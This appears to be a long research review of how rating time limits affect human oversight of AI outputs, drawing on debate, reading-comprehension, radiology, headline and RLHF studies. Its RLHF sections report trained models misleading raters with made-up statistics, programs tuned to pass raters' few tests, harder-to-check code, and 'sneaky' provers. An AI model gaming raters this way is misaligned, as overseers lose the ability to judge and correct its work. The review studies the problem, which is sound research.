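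Time limits also restrict which oversight methods raters can use. MMLU participants learned to cross-examine the assistant by asking about each answer option separately and resetting the conversation in between, so that an earlier mistake could not influence the next reply. Their conversations averaged 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets, compared with 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets on QuALITY, a difference that Bowman and colleagues attribute largely to the time limit. A method that needs twenty minutes to work will fail in an experiment with a five-minute limit, even if it would succeed in practice.

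The distinction between information and concepts is partly one of degree, since people acquire concepts by spending time on them. In practice, it matters whether raters could get what they are missing in the minutes they might plausibly have, and for some AI outputs they could. A programmer may understand every line of a large program written by an AI system but not have the days needed to read it. Lack of time is the actual problem in that case, not a substitute for a more capable system, so results from hurried readers should carry over fairly well. Those results are a poorer guide to supervising a proof or scientific theory that raters could not follow however much time they had.

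### Hiding the text and using non-experts

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) handicapped the rater by hiding the source text. AI systems or people who have read the text argue about the answer, and the rater sees only their arguments. This removes the need for a time limit, because the rater can take an hour and still not know what the text says. Fast readers have no advantage, and slow methods can be tested fairly. The answer key is as easy to produce as before, because anyone can write it after reading the text.

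Hiding the text also prevents the rater from looking things up, which brings the experiment closer to supervising a system that knows more than the rater. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), citing Kenton and colleagues (2024), notes that a very capable AI system would probably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Access to a document reproduces little of that advantage. In some of these experiments the debaters can also cite verified quotations, so the rater receives true evidence that nobody could guarantee in a real case.

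The type of handicap appears to affect the findings. As Carro and colleagues summarize the literature, debate beat consultancy (a single adviser arguing for one answer) in Michael and colleagues' hidden-text experiment. Parrish and colleagues gave raters 90 seconds with the text, and short debates did not improve accuracy. When neither side had privileged information, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the rater answer directly. These experiments also differ in other ways, so the handicap may not fully explain the different results.

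In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story they never saw, so they could not check the debaters' claims. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon or making the argument longer. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers had kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

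Using non-experts is closer to Cotra's original proposal and seems the most direct way to study missing concepts. But it needs an answer key that non-experts cannot provide, and the gap in knowledge varies from person to person. For example, Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from the MMLU task who scored 84% alone and was apparently very good at trivia.

Non-experts sometimes understand a question and lack only the facts to answer it. Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, using questions that were simple in structure but required specialist knowledge. In one, participants had to choose between two statements about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, one saying that the government had banned such flights and the other that it had funded research and then lost interest. Anyone can understand both statements,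 but participants weren't allowed to look up which was true. A short web search would settle many such questions, so this handicap is more like a time limit than the term "non-expert" suggests.

### Recent experiments and their clocks

Three recent experiments handicap human raters through what they know or can see, without a time limit. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. The participants exchanged messages with two AI debaters or with one AI adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single system. The raters lacked expertise and also held strong prior beliefs, a handicap that reading tests don't create.

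| Experiment | Handicap | Source of the gold label | Time figures in the description of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | No specialist knowledge, strong prior beliefs | Expert checks against journal articles | About 11 minutes per task on average |
| Carro and colleagues | No specialist knowledge, no outside sources | Specialist sources such as NASA | 3 to 10 minutes for group discussions |
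| Liu and colleagues | Hidden story | The story's published solution | 15 minutes expected for the whole session, and at least 61 to 83 seconds for the debate |

Only the first of these figures is an average of the time raters actually spent, and it includes writing questions to the AI systems and justifying the verdict as well as judging. The other two experiments took steps against rushing. Liu and colleagues made participants wait before opening each new speech and excluded 29 whose estimated reading speed exceeded 400 words a minute. Carro and colleagues excluded people who finished very quickly.

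Both also kept the reading short. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate takes about two and a half minutes to read at an average speed. Short debates suit paid volunteers, but they limit how much evidence a rater can receive, much as a time limit does. Raters can still put in different amounts of effort, with one reading the debate once and another spending ten minutes comparing the arguments. Without individual judging times, researchers cannot tell whether a rater who gave a wrong verdict lacked knowledge or stopped early.

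## How accuracy changes when raters get more time

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recorded how long raters took. They gave 194 people 90 seconds with a long story, and in a pilot they varied the limit between 60 and 120 seconds. The extra time made almost no difference to accuracy, even though people who read such stories in full answer nearly every question correctly.

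### Ninety seconds with a long story

Parrish and colleagues took stories and questions from a draft of the QuALITY dataset and cut each question from four options to two, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The wrong answer was either the one most hurried readers had chosen or the one most people who read the full story had named as the best decoy. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one option or the other in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations from the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a rater chose their option, so those arguing for a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

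The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had passed a short reading test. They could study the question and its two options for as long as they liked before starting the timer. The story then appeared, along with the writers' material in two of the three conditions. After 90 seconds everything disappeared, and the rater had 30 more seconds to answer. Each rater worked in all three conditions but never saw the same question twice.

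| What raters saw | Accuracy | Median time used |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 63–70% | 69 seconds |
| Story and quotations | 72–74% | 54 seconds |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 68–72% | 57 seconds |

The accuracy figures are ranges because Parrish and colleagues report them separately for three groups of questions, based on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Guessing would give 50%. Quotations helped raters, presumably by sending them to the right part of the story, but adding the arguments did not. Raters chose an option more often when its argument was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, and the correct arguments were no longer than the misleading ones. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 raters said they had chosen to ignore the arguments.

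The pilot used a separate pool of 55 raters, who began with a 60-second limit. Several complained that they could not read the arguments in time. Parrish and colleagues raised the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round, and to 120 seconds for half of those in the third. Accuracy rose very slightly between 60 and 90 seconds, mostly when raters had only the story, and fell slightly at 120 seconds. The longer limits also came in later rounds, when raters had had more practice, which should have made the extra time look more useful than it was.

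### Five minutes and a second round of arguments

Unlike real debaters, the writers in this experiment had not answered each other's arguments. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose their raters more carefully, keeping the better half of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment.

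The raters judged each question twice, before and after seeing the second round of material, and could abstain. Under the initial rules, abstaining paid better unless a rater was at least 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues later raised that threshold to 75%. The table gives the second judgments.

| Abstaining pays below | What raters saw | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
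| 60% sure | Story, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Story, quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When raters did not abstain, they were right 78–83% of the time in all four rows, and the arguments made no statistically significant difference. The second look did not help much either. Under the 60% rule, raters who saw only the story and quotations were right on 74.8% of items both times. Under the 75% rule, the share of correct verdicts rose by three or four points, but only because raters abstained less, and they made just as many mistakes as before.

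The 16 raters in the later experiment, who had a longer limit, scored higher than the raters with 90 seconds, but the extra time may not be the reason. They were the best of a group that Parrish and colleagues had already screened, and they could decline the items they found hardest.

### Why the extra seconds did not help

Most raters did not use all the time they had. In the 90-second experiment, median times ranged from 54 to 69 seconds, so more than half of the raters stopped before the limit. In the pilot for the later experiment, the better raters had up to five minutes with the story but typically spent 117 seconds on it, and three-quarters of them finished within 195 seconds. If raters with a 120-second limit stop after 60 seconds, comparing them with raters who have a 60-second limit does not show how extra time affects accuracy.

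Even raters who used every second could read very little. At 238 words a minute, 60 seconds covers about 5% of a 5,000-word story and 120 seconds about 10%. Suppose that the answer, like the error in the ten-step calculation earlier, is equally likely to be anywhere, and that a rater who hasn't reached it guesses. Accuracy is then 50% plus half the share of the story that the rater has read:

| Minutes | Share of the story read | Accuracy |
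|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% |
| 10 | 48% | 74% |
| 21 | 100% | 100% |

On this simple account, raising the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds adds 2.4 percentage points to accuracy. With accuracy around 65%, a study would need about 6,000 verdicts under each limit for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gain of that size, so a pilot could easily miss it.

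With the story alone, the raters were 63–70% accurate. This is better than the arithmetic predicts, because they searched for keywords instead of reading from the top and because some wrong options sound less plausible than others. Both advantages come early, and another 30 seconds of searching adds little once the obvious search terms have failed.

According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, 13 radiologists spent an average of three minutes and 16 seconds searching CT scans of the lungs for small growths called nodules, and looked at 26.7% of the lung tissue. Each found between 47 and 114 of the 157 nodules, and those who covered more of the lung tended to find more. Almost every nodule they found lay close to a point where they had looked. The places they looked at contained 86 to 143 of the nodules, far more than a random quarter of the lung would contain, so they were skilled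 at choosing where to look.

Readers who finish the story do much better. QuALITY's untimed raters were right 91% of the time, against 48% for those with 45 seconds. Those raters chose among four options, however, and Parrish and colleagues' raters chose between two, so the raw percentages are not comparable. One rough correction assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses evenly. If $p$ is accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of pure guessing, the share of questions to which the rater knows the answer is

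$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

After correcting for guessing, the share of questions that raters could answer is 31% for QuALITY's timed raters and 88% for its untimed raters. For Parrish and colleagues' raters who had only the story, it is between 25% and 40%. Doubling the time from 45 to 90 seconds seems to have changed little, while reading the whole story nearly tripled the share. The correction is crude because Parrish and colleagues chose the most tempting wrong options, which makes a two-way choice harder than the formula assumes.

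### Why comparing slow and fast raters misleads

Parrish and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the time raters spent and their accuracy in any of the three conditions. Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Much Ado About Time*, found much the same among people who marked which of 157 household activities appeared in short videos. The time a worker spent had a correlation of 0.227 with the share of the activities present that they marked, and of 0.036 with the share of their marks that were correct.

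Raters in these comparisons chose their own pace, so the results don't show that time hardly matters. Suppose an expert takes two minutes per item and is right 85% of the time, while a novice takes four minutes and is right 75% of the time. Both might gain five percentage points from another two minutes, but comparing them would suggest that two extra minutes lower accuracy by ten points. Such comparisons can also overstate the benefit of extra time, since conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate.

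Differences between items cause the same problem within one rater's work, because raters judge easy items faster and more accurately. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), a theoretical paper, cites laboratory findings that faster answers are more accurate under normal conditions, but slower answers are more accurate when experimenters reward speed. *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) examined 29 datasets from cognitive tasks and found no consistent relationship between small changes in speed and accuracy.

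In radiology, observational and experimental findings differ. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a retrospective review of 27 CT reports that contained errors. Radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on them, compared with 25.0 minutes on reports without errors. In an experiment that controlled reading speed, faster reading led to many more errors.

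### What happens when the experimenter sets the pace

In one experiment, researchers first measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at double speed. Halving each person's usual time puts slow and fast readers under comparable pressure, which a single limit for everyone does not. With only five readers, though, the size of the effect is uncertain.

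Whitaker and Cox, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, found the opposite pattern with simpler images. They asked 21 student radiographers whether each of 30 X-rays, mostly of limbs, was normal, and randomly assigned them to have 15 seconds, 30 seconds or unlimited time per image. Accuracy was 82.9%, 78.2% and 74.5% respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, and one weak student in the unlimited group may have lowered its average. Students with more time made more errors mainly because they called more normal images abnormal. Whitaker and Cox suggest that people dwell on doubtful areas until they see a problem, and they describe an earlier experiment in which 14 radiologists also raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. Raters of AI outputs with more time might likewise convince themselves that a good answer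 has a fault.

The two results may differ partly because the images differ in how much there is to take in. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of colon scans, distinguishes examinations with one or a few images, where rapid reading may do little harm, from those with many, where it is commonly harmful. In this respect, rating a long AI-written report is more like reading an abdominal CT scan, and rating a one-line answer is more like reading a wrist X-ray.

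Judging whether a news headline is true is closer to rating text. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed 1,012 people 16 political headlines each. One group answered with no time limit. The other group had to answer within seven seconds, the average time people took to read a headline in a pre-test, while remembering a pattern of five dots. This group then saw each headline again and could revise their answers with no time limit or memory task.

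Time pressure mainly made people believe more false headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Their belief in true headlines changed little, except that they became more doubtful of true headlines unfavorable to their own party. Bago and colleagues compared each person's hurried and revised answers and estimated the improvement at 0.36 in log odds. If a hurried person accepts 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, an improvement of that size would lower the false positive rate to about 23%, assuming acceptance of true headlines stayed the same.

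In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) varied only the time limit. They assigned 760 people to judge 32 headlines with either a six-second limit or no limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. Their estimate of $d'$, which measures how well people tell true from false, was 1.17 with the limit and 1.44 without it. People under time pressure made more errors on both true and false headlines, and were no more inclined to call a headline true than people without a limit.

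*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* sent current headlines to people's phones during the day, and its results agree with those of Bago and colleagues. A seven-second limit made false headlines seem more accurate but did not change how accurate true ones seemed. It is therefore still unclear whether hurry makes raters more credulous or just more erratic. Credulity would be worse for AI training because it would specifically reward convincing mistakes.

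### Assigned viewing times for AI images

Much of the recent work on time and AI outputs tests whether people can tell AI-generated images from photographs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people spent 7.3 seconds per image on average and were right 53.8% of the time. Quick answers were close to chance and slower ones were more accurate, but people chose how long to look, so the difference could reflect more careful people or easier images.

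*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) used a public website that collected about 750,000 answers from 50,444 people. After their first five images, visitors were randomly given 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or unlimited time to view each one. As viewing time increased, accuracy on AI-generated images rose from 72% to 77%, then 80% and 82%. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after five seconds. More time gives viewers more chances to find a flaw that proves an image is fake, such as an impossible hand, but no detail in a photograph can prove that it is real.

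The same asymmetry applies to checking a written answer for errors. But this experiment and the ones on headlines and medical images used items that people can judge without much reading. None involved judging an AI-written answer, and people wrote even the arguments in the QuALITY experiments.

### Where the curve is flat and where it rises

For short items, accuracy rises within seconds and then levels off, much like Wickelgren's curve. Sultan and colleagues' pilot participants took a median of 6.9 seconds per headline without a limit, and a limit just below that lowered accuracy by three points. Longer limits would soon have made no difference, because people would already have finished.

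For a long story, the evidence suggests that accuracy rises twice as raters get more time. It rises in the first minute, as raters rule out implausible options and try a few searches. It then barely changes between one and two minutes, and possibly up to five, judging by the unassisted scores of Bowman and colleagues' participants. People who read the whole story do far better, so accuracy must rise again later.

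Neither Parrish and colleagues nor the earlier QuALITY experiments tested a limit between five minutes and a full reading, so we can only guess where the second rise occurs and how steep it is. If raters simply keep reading, then by the coverage arithmetic, accuracy would rise by a little over two points a minute until they reach the end. Wickelgren's formula cannot produce a second rise, because its gains always shrink. Fitting it to the first two minutes would put the ceiling near 70% and wrongly suggest that more time would not help.

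Accuracy levels off again once raters have read everything, and the level it reaches depends on the item. In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers chest X-rays for different lengths of time, including a quarter of a second. According to Whitaker and Cox's summary, a brief flash was largely enough for obvious cancers, but observers missed a substantial share of the subtle ones even with unlimited time.

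## What training on human approval does to time-limited raters

The experiments described so far varied the raters' time and kept the outputs the same. Training an AI system on raters' approval changes the outputs, because the system learns to write what raters approve of. Later raters must judge these new outputs in the same number of minutes, and how well they do so depends partly on the kind of mistakes that earlier raters made.

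### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose one answer to a question is right and another is wrong, and careful raters pick the right one 90% of the time. Under the standard formula, the reward model then scores the right answer 2.2 points higher. If raters guess on three items in ten, they pick the right answer 78% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 1.3 points. The right answer still scores higher, so an AI system still gains by being right. More ratings also reduce the uncertainty in the measured 78%, whose standard error falls from about four percentage points after 100 ratings to 0.4 after 10,000.

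Collecting more ratings does not remove errors that many raters share. Suppose that when two answers are equally correct, hurried raters choose the one with a quotation 70% of the time, whether or not the quotation is genuine. The reward model learns to add 0.85 points for a quotation, and more ratings only make that figure more precise. If training could raise an AI system's share of correct answers from 50% to 55%, its average score would go up by 0.06 points. Inventing a quotation for every answer would add 0.85 points and requires no knowledge of the subject. A rater habit like this shifts a test result by a fixed amount, but training moves the system towards what the habit rewards, so the habit affects more and more outputs.

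Random errors still do some harm. If raters guess on 90% of the hardest items, the gap between right and wrong answers to those items falls to 0.16 points, and a habit worth 0.85 points outweighs it. A reward model trained on few ratings also contains chance errors, and training tends to produce the outputs that the reward model happens to score too highly.

Raters share a well-documented preference for agreeable answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made AI systems less truthful. Haste could increase shared errors or random ones, and the main experiments did not determine which.

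### Three minutes per question, ten per program

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces outputs that fool people, using about 150 hours of human study. They used RLHF to train two language models with seven billion parameters each, one for QuALITY reading questions and one for programming problems. Raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which version had written them, and had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program.

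For a reading question, the AI system chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question and the argument, and rated their confidence that the choice was correct. Confidence above 50% counted as approval. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task. After a trial round they kept 35 and 10, dropping people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the AI system.

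The researchers trained the reading system separately with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI systems. The table shows the raters' results before and after each kind of training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
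|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs in all three cases, but the systems barely became more correct. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 percentage points on programming. After task-specific training, raters choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

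Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the system failed cannot explain the increase. Each rate is based on about a hundred questions, so the margin of error is ten points or more either way. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result either.

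The effort measures described earlier also don't suggest that raters tried less hard on outputs from after training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions for both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

### How the trained systems passed quick checks

The raters' methods were sensible for people with little time. Programmers often looked first for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, then ran a few simple tests. After training, the wrong programs contained fewer such lines and could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

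In one case, the trained system's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests but every test the rater wrote. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions (small named parts that a reader can check separately) and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on tests and less on reading the code.

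On reading questions, both versions made up evidence, but the trained system's was more convincing. In one case, the rater cited its made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing. The earlier version often made its errors easier to spot by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, whereas the trained system argued consistently for the wrong answer.

Extra time to reread such arguments may not help raters. They accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers before the model's task-specific training and about two-thirds afterwards. If the arguments themselves now mislead most raters, those raters face the negative drift described earlier.

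### Where the training rewards came from

These results do not show that hurried ratings in training caused the effect, because none of the three rewards came from raters with an enforced time limit. The task-specific reward model learned from raters whom Khan and colleagues told to do their best without time constraints. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose their own pace. Wen and colleagues suggest they may spend only a minute or so on a verdict, but did not measure this.

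The programming reward came from a rule modelled on raters' behaviour, not directly from raters. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This rule agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). It therefore imitates a rater who checks little, but a lack of time is only one possible reason for checking little. Raters may also lack skill or motivation.

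The researchers also used only one time limit per task, so the experiment cannot show whether raters with twenty minutes would have caught the wrong answers, or how much of the 24-point increase would remain. To separate the effects, researchers could collect ratings of the same outputs under short and long limits, train one system on each set, and then have new raters judge both systems under several limits.

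In a further test, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on gold labels, so that only correct outputs earned a reward, and had raters judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

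### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025) that the training setup was unrealistic. They examined the published code and found that, on reading questions, neither reward model saw the passage during training. Each received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

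The AI system itself saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, while the full passages averaged 5,000. Using another language model as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. When a system cannot find the right answer, it can earn more reward only by arguing more convincingly. Chandna and colleagues also found that about a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

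They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or instructions as well as on the missing text.

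Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long text. This is partly right, since a rater can read only about a fifth of such a passage in three minutes. But a rater can use those three minutes to look up a name or a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The setup therefore resembles a time limit so short that raters read none of the source.

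The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and makes the 24-point figure a poor estimate for commercial training. It does not overturn the finding that raters were bad at judging these outputs. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment. Their improved system still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and nobody has measured whether its wrong answers were more convincing than before. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

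*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some further evidence that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a system's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a benchmark about marketplace products, the system also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and literally true but misleading statements. These results concern the system's language and its ratings, so they bear on time limits only indirectly.

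### Training for solutions that are quick to check

Training that rewards only correct answers can also make outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on school-level math problems, rewarding it whenever its final answer was right. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible.

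The researchers then asked 75 raters to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Raters saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and were paid the same whether they were right or wrong. After excluding four raters who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. Raters were less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on those from before training, and took longer to reach correct verdicts. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

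In the drift-diffusion model, this combination of slower and less accurate verdicts indicates weaker evidence per second. The length of the items may be part of the cause. One sample item, from a stage that was easier to judge, has about 250 words and already takes an average reader about a minute to read. The instructions told raters that they might not have time to read everything. A longer limit might therefore have restored some of the lost accuracy, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one limit in this experiment.

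They also tried a training method intended to keep solutions checkable. It runs in rounds and uses a much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human rater.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers.
2. The large model writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
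3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so it learns to spot the errors that fooled its predecessor.

Over the rounds, raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those from before any training, and more of them were correct. But the model solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The method also needs known answers, and the researchers tested it only on simple math, where solutions are easier to check than most long outputs.

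The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot, raters' accuracy on them fell from round to round, which would mean that the model learned to hide its errors from people as well as from the verifier. But only ten raters took part, with a one-minute limit, and they judged the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice would normally raise accuracy in later rounds and so hide a decline, but fatigue could cause one. In the same pilot, accuracy did not change significantly on solutions from a model trained only to convince successive verifiers.

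*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another learn to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The rewritten solutions appeared easier to follow without any loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves measuring how well people judge them to future work.

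## How long raters spend on each comparison

In the experiments on AI-written solutions, arguments and programs, time limits ranged from 45 seconds to ten minutes per item. These limits are hard to compare with ordinary rating work because few research teams publish how long paid raters usually take. The available figures range from under a minute to about ten minutes per item, partly because tasks differ and partly because teams count different things as judging time.

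### The published figures

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from OpenAI, estimated that raters took 2.5 minutes to read a passage from a book and 1.5 minutes for each comparison of AI-written summaries of it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), also from OpenAI, describes a system that searches the web and answers questions with references. Raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two of its answers, so the project's 21,548 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) timed people with climate-related degrees as they scored single answers on eight qualities.

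Other figures give the time that raters were supposed to take. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to compare answers from two chat systems. They allotted seven minutes per example and paid $1.75. They calculated that payment from the seven minutes at $15 an hour, so it isn't separate evidence of how long judging took. A rater who finished in half the time would have earned $30 an hour.

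A reader can sometimes estimate the average time per comparison from a project's total hours. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which studied summaries of Reddit posts, reports that its training set took "thousands of labeler hours" and used up to 64,000 comparisons to train its reward models. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, each comparison took about two to eight minutes on average.

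| Study | Task | What the rater reads | Raters | Minutes per item | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Compare two summaries | Book passage and summaries | OpenAI's raters | 4.0, or 2.3 in groups of three | Measured |
| Nakano and colleagues | Compare two answers | Two long-form answers with references | 56 contractors, most with degrees | About 10 | Measured average |
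| Bulian and colleagues | Score one answer on eight qualities | About 60 to 90 words | 32 people with climate-related degrees | Under 1 for nearly every quality | Measured |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Compare two summaries | Reddit post and two short summaries | Freelancers and agency workers | 2 to 8 | Inferred from total hours |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Compare two chat answers | Up to 2,048 tokens per answer | Prolific participants | 7 | Allowed, and matched by pay |
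| Wen and colleagues | Judge a program | One AI-written program | 10 engineering and computer science students | 9.0 to 9.3 | Measured, with a limit of 10 |
| Parrish and colleagues | Choose between two answers about a story | Long story, searched in part | Mechanical Turk workers | 0.9 to 1.2 | Measured median, with a limit of 1.5 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Judge a math solution | About 250 words in one example | 75 raters | 0.75 | Allowed |
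| Popular Science | Rate an answer from Bard | One answer | Google's contractors | As little as 3 | Allowed |

None of the measured times is for the most common kind of item in RLHF, a choice between two chat answers without references. The closest figure is the seven minutes that Malaviya and colleagues allowed, and their raters may have used much less time.

### Where the time goes

Bulian and colleagues timed each stage of a rating. Raters first read the question and answer and confirmed that they understood them. They then scored four qualities of presentation, such as style and tone, followed by four qualities of content, such as accuracy and completeness. For most of the seven AI systems, the reading stage took longer than scoring all four presentation qualities. Scoring content generally took longer than scoring presentation.

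Raters took less time to give high scores than low ones. This is partly because the form required raters who gave one of the two lowest scores to identify specific faults before moving on. But the pattern also held among scores of 3, 4 and 5, which required nothing extra. Raters may slow down when they notice something doubtful, or poor answers may be harder to judge. The form also gives hurried raters a reason to avoid the two lowest scores, since a middling score lets them skip identifying faults.

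Raters scored accuracy faster than the other content qualities, although outside checking could help most with accuracy. They were allowed to look something up quickly, but were told to choose "I don't know" if they would need more research. For many answers they also had an AI-written critique, with quotations from Wikipedia for the content qualities. To test the procedure, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers with one known flaw each. Although the raters had relevant degrees, a majority of them, working at this pace, identified only 60% of the flaws without the critiques and 77% with them.

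### How timings can mislead

Recorded times depend on whether they include reading. In the book project, comparing summaries was about twice as fast as writing one when reading time was excluded, but only about 40% faster when it was included. The medians from Parrish and colleagues leave out the time raters spent on the question beforehand. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), which used much shorter summaries than the book project, raters were also quickest at comparing, slower at writing criticism and slowest at writing a summary.

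Batches make the time per comparison look shorter. The book project usually asked raters for three comparisons at once, covering every pair among three summaries of the same passage. Raters read the passage only once, so reading took only about 0.8 minutes per comparison. All three comparisons took about seven minutes together, compared with twelve if done separately.

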